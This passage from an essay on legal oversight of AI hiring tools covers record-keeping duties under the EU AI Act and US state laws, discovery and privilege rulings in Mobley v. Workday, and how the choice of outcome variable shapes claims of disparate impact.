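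The provider must also record what the system is designed to optimise for, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and keep this documentation for ten years. Public authorities can demand the documentation and, under some conditions, the training data. Rejected applicants can't demand either, but they can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. That explanation is unlikely to show how the scores would have changed with a different outcome variable.

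The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments then backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. On that timetable, the most direct legal test of the record-keeping idea has not yet started.

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep for four years the data that such systems use and produce, including data used to develop or customise a tool for a particular employer. The requirement could therefore exclude a vendor's general training data. The rules also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence when someone sues.

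Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group or use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The zip code ban is easy to understand and check, but other candidate features can stand in for an address, so the ban on discriminatory effects matters more.

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required employers to assess each tool's impact every year, and developers to tell employers what kinds of data they had trained the tool on. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower one centred on notices and explanations to the people affected. Connecticut's law has applied since October 2026 and, Mills reports, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That leaves an employer responsible for the effects of a tool it buys, but doesn't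 by itself give anyone the records needed to explain those effects.

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) later began closing its pending disparate-impact cases. It had already withdrawn its guidance on how to assess AI hiring tools for adverse impact. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, though they can expect much less help from the EEOC, which used to investigate such claims.

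### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit, against Workday, is quite different from the imaginary trial of the real estate company. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley applied to more than 100 jobs with companies that use it and got none, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). He alleges that Workday's AI discriminated by race, age and disability.

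The court had earlier let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because employers allegedly delegate part of the hiring decision to Workday's tools. The court contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because the employer alone chose the criterion. So Workday's liability may depend on who made which choices.

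The complaint alleges, in part, that one tool is trained only on data about a company's current employees, and so helps to build a uniform workforce unlike the pool of applicants. Workday replies that this product only connects employers to other companies' AI features. Another tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates how well they match, from "strong" to "low". Workday denies that this tool predicts anyone's success in a job. If Workday is right, the important choice may be how the tool decides that two skills match.

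In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim together. They must have applied through Workday since September 2020 and been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI without receiving a recommendation. The standard for this step was lenient, and the court didn't find that anyone had discriminated. It left for later whether employers' preferences or Workday's own algorithms explain any disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues expect that people could use stored files to answer that question.

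The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* have struggled to obtain such files. They asked which groups the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data belonged to, and Workday answered that no such data existed. In a 2025 discovery order, the court accepted that answer. It postponed a decision on a wider request for documents about how Workday develops its services, because the two sides hadn't established whether they had tried to resolve that dispute themselves.

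The plaintiffs caused some of the delay. In January 2026 the judge criticised their lawyers in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had not sent any demands for evidence to Workday's customers, although they had held a customer list since October. They also had not filed the arguments about the bias tests that another judge had requested.

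The most important ruling on evidence came in May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company, and nobody had submitted them to a regulator. The privilege also covered the testing code and results, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers. The plaintiffs had argued, among other things, that Workday failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. The district judge upheld the ruling in June.

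The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the data, but its contract leaves ownership with the customers, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. The contract lets Workday produce data under a court order, but the court held that this wasn't enough, because Workday had no right to obtain the data whenever it wished. When the plaintiffs demanded the data from customers, some told them to ask Workday, and the court could only encourage everyone to cooperate.

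The plaintiffs did win access to the workforce reports that Workday files with federal agencies. The reports are relevant because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, but they show the make-up of its workforce, not the design of a model.

In a 2026 ruling, the court allowed new allegations that the tools pick up proxies for disability. It also accepted that California law can cover Workday's conduct in California, even when the applicant lives elsewhere. The court struck out a new race-based theory and a new attempt to treat Workday as the direct employer because they went beyond the changes to the complaint it had permitted, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint and denied all liability.

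More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If it breaks up the age group, each person would have to sue separately, and few could afford the experts that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind.

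In one of its arguments, Workday compares the plaintiffs' statements about 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with those about nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. People join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their statements would look much alike whether or not the AI had influenced some of the rejections. It would be better to look at all of each employer's applicants and check whether older people's chances changed after the employer switched a feature on. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert couldn't have done this.

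After nearly four years of litigation, the public record still doesn't show what Workday's models were trained to predict, whose records they learned from or which features the builders considered. Workday has given the plaintiffs volumes of documents, so their lawyers may know more. PYMNTS, summarising an article by another law firm, reports that Workday had to produce historical data used in its bias audits, but that is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

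### Secrecy, missing data and the definition of good work

Vendors have a reason to resist inspection, since what they sell is largely the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues see this as a particular danger when public agencies buy software they can't build or maintain. They suggest that such an agency may also be unable to afford updates, leaving it with predictions based on old data. In litigation, though, trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection, because a judge can let the other side's experts inspect the files under a confidentiality order. The rulings against the plaintiffs in the Workday case rested on legal privilege and on who controls the data.

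Privilege may prove the more serious obstacle because firms can plan for it. Houston Harbaugh advises companies that want to keep their bias tests confidential to have lawyers select the data and define the methods from the start. A firm that follows this advice may test its tools more thoroughly than it otherwise would, but outsiders won't see the results. But a firm that cites favourable tests in its defence risks having to disclose the data behind them, and tests carried out to satisfy a regulator are harder to present as legal advice. A law that required a standard set of records would therefore do more to overcome privilege than one that only encouraged firms to test.

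Data can be inspected only if firms keep them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that storage could be expensive for services such as web search and online advertising, which take in enormous amounts of data. But they point out that governments have imposed heavy record-keeping before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required firms to record every transaction in a $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract. Hiring files are much smaller. The Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration* received fewer than 90,000 applications in more than three years.

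Privacy is a better reason than cost to hesitate about keeping records. The most useful records would include rejected applicants, and checking for racial bias requires recording or estimating race. Applicants may not want an employer to keep their records after rejecting them, or to hold data on their race, and European data-protection law generally requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias only under strict conditions. An independent body could hold the records instead, so that employers never see an individual applicant's race.

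Even when the files are complete, a court may accept the employer's idea of a good worker. American judges often say that they are not a "super-personnel department" that second-guesses business decisions. Employers have to show more under disparate-impact law, but if the court agrees that length of stay is a legitimate aim, a screener that predicts it well is already partly justified. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, though Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way.

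Kleinberg and colleagues think algorithms make the employer's claim of necessity easier to test. An expert can produce several rankings of the same applicants, each with a smaller disparity than the last, and calculate what each would cost the employer. A court might learn, for instance, that raising women's share of hires from 30% to 40% would reduce predicted sales by 1%. An employer that had called the disparity unavoidable would then have to argue that avoiding a 1% loss in sales justifies it.

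The weakness is that the estimated loss from fairer hiring depends on the outcome variable. At the data-entry firm described earlier, each woman hired in place of a man appears to lose the firm five hours a week if it measures hours, and nothing if it measures records per hour. An expert who accepts the employer's outcome variable will therefore report an exact figure for the loss that may result from the choice in dispute. The court has to compare outcome variables before it considers that figure.

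It's harder still to prove why someone chose an outcome. A firm that picks hours at work as its outcome because it wants fewer women commits disparate treatment, but a firm that picks it because it has good timesheets does not, and the two firms' stored files could be identical. Past appraisals and promotions may contradict an invented reason, but often the firm hasn't invented one. The team at CarCorp, for example, changed its outcome because of the data it had.

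Disparate-impact law can reach such a choice because it doesn't require a motive. The federal retreat therefore matters most for careless choices of outcome, which are probably far more common than malicious ones. Private plaintiffs and the states can still challenge careless choices, but the Workday plaintiffs have had difficulty getting the necessary evidence from a vendor and its customers. The AI Act's requirement to write down the reasons for a design choice would help a little. A firm can write a self-serving explanation, but it then has to defend that explanation when an examiner compares it with the firm's other records.
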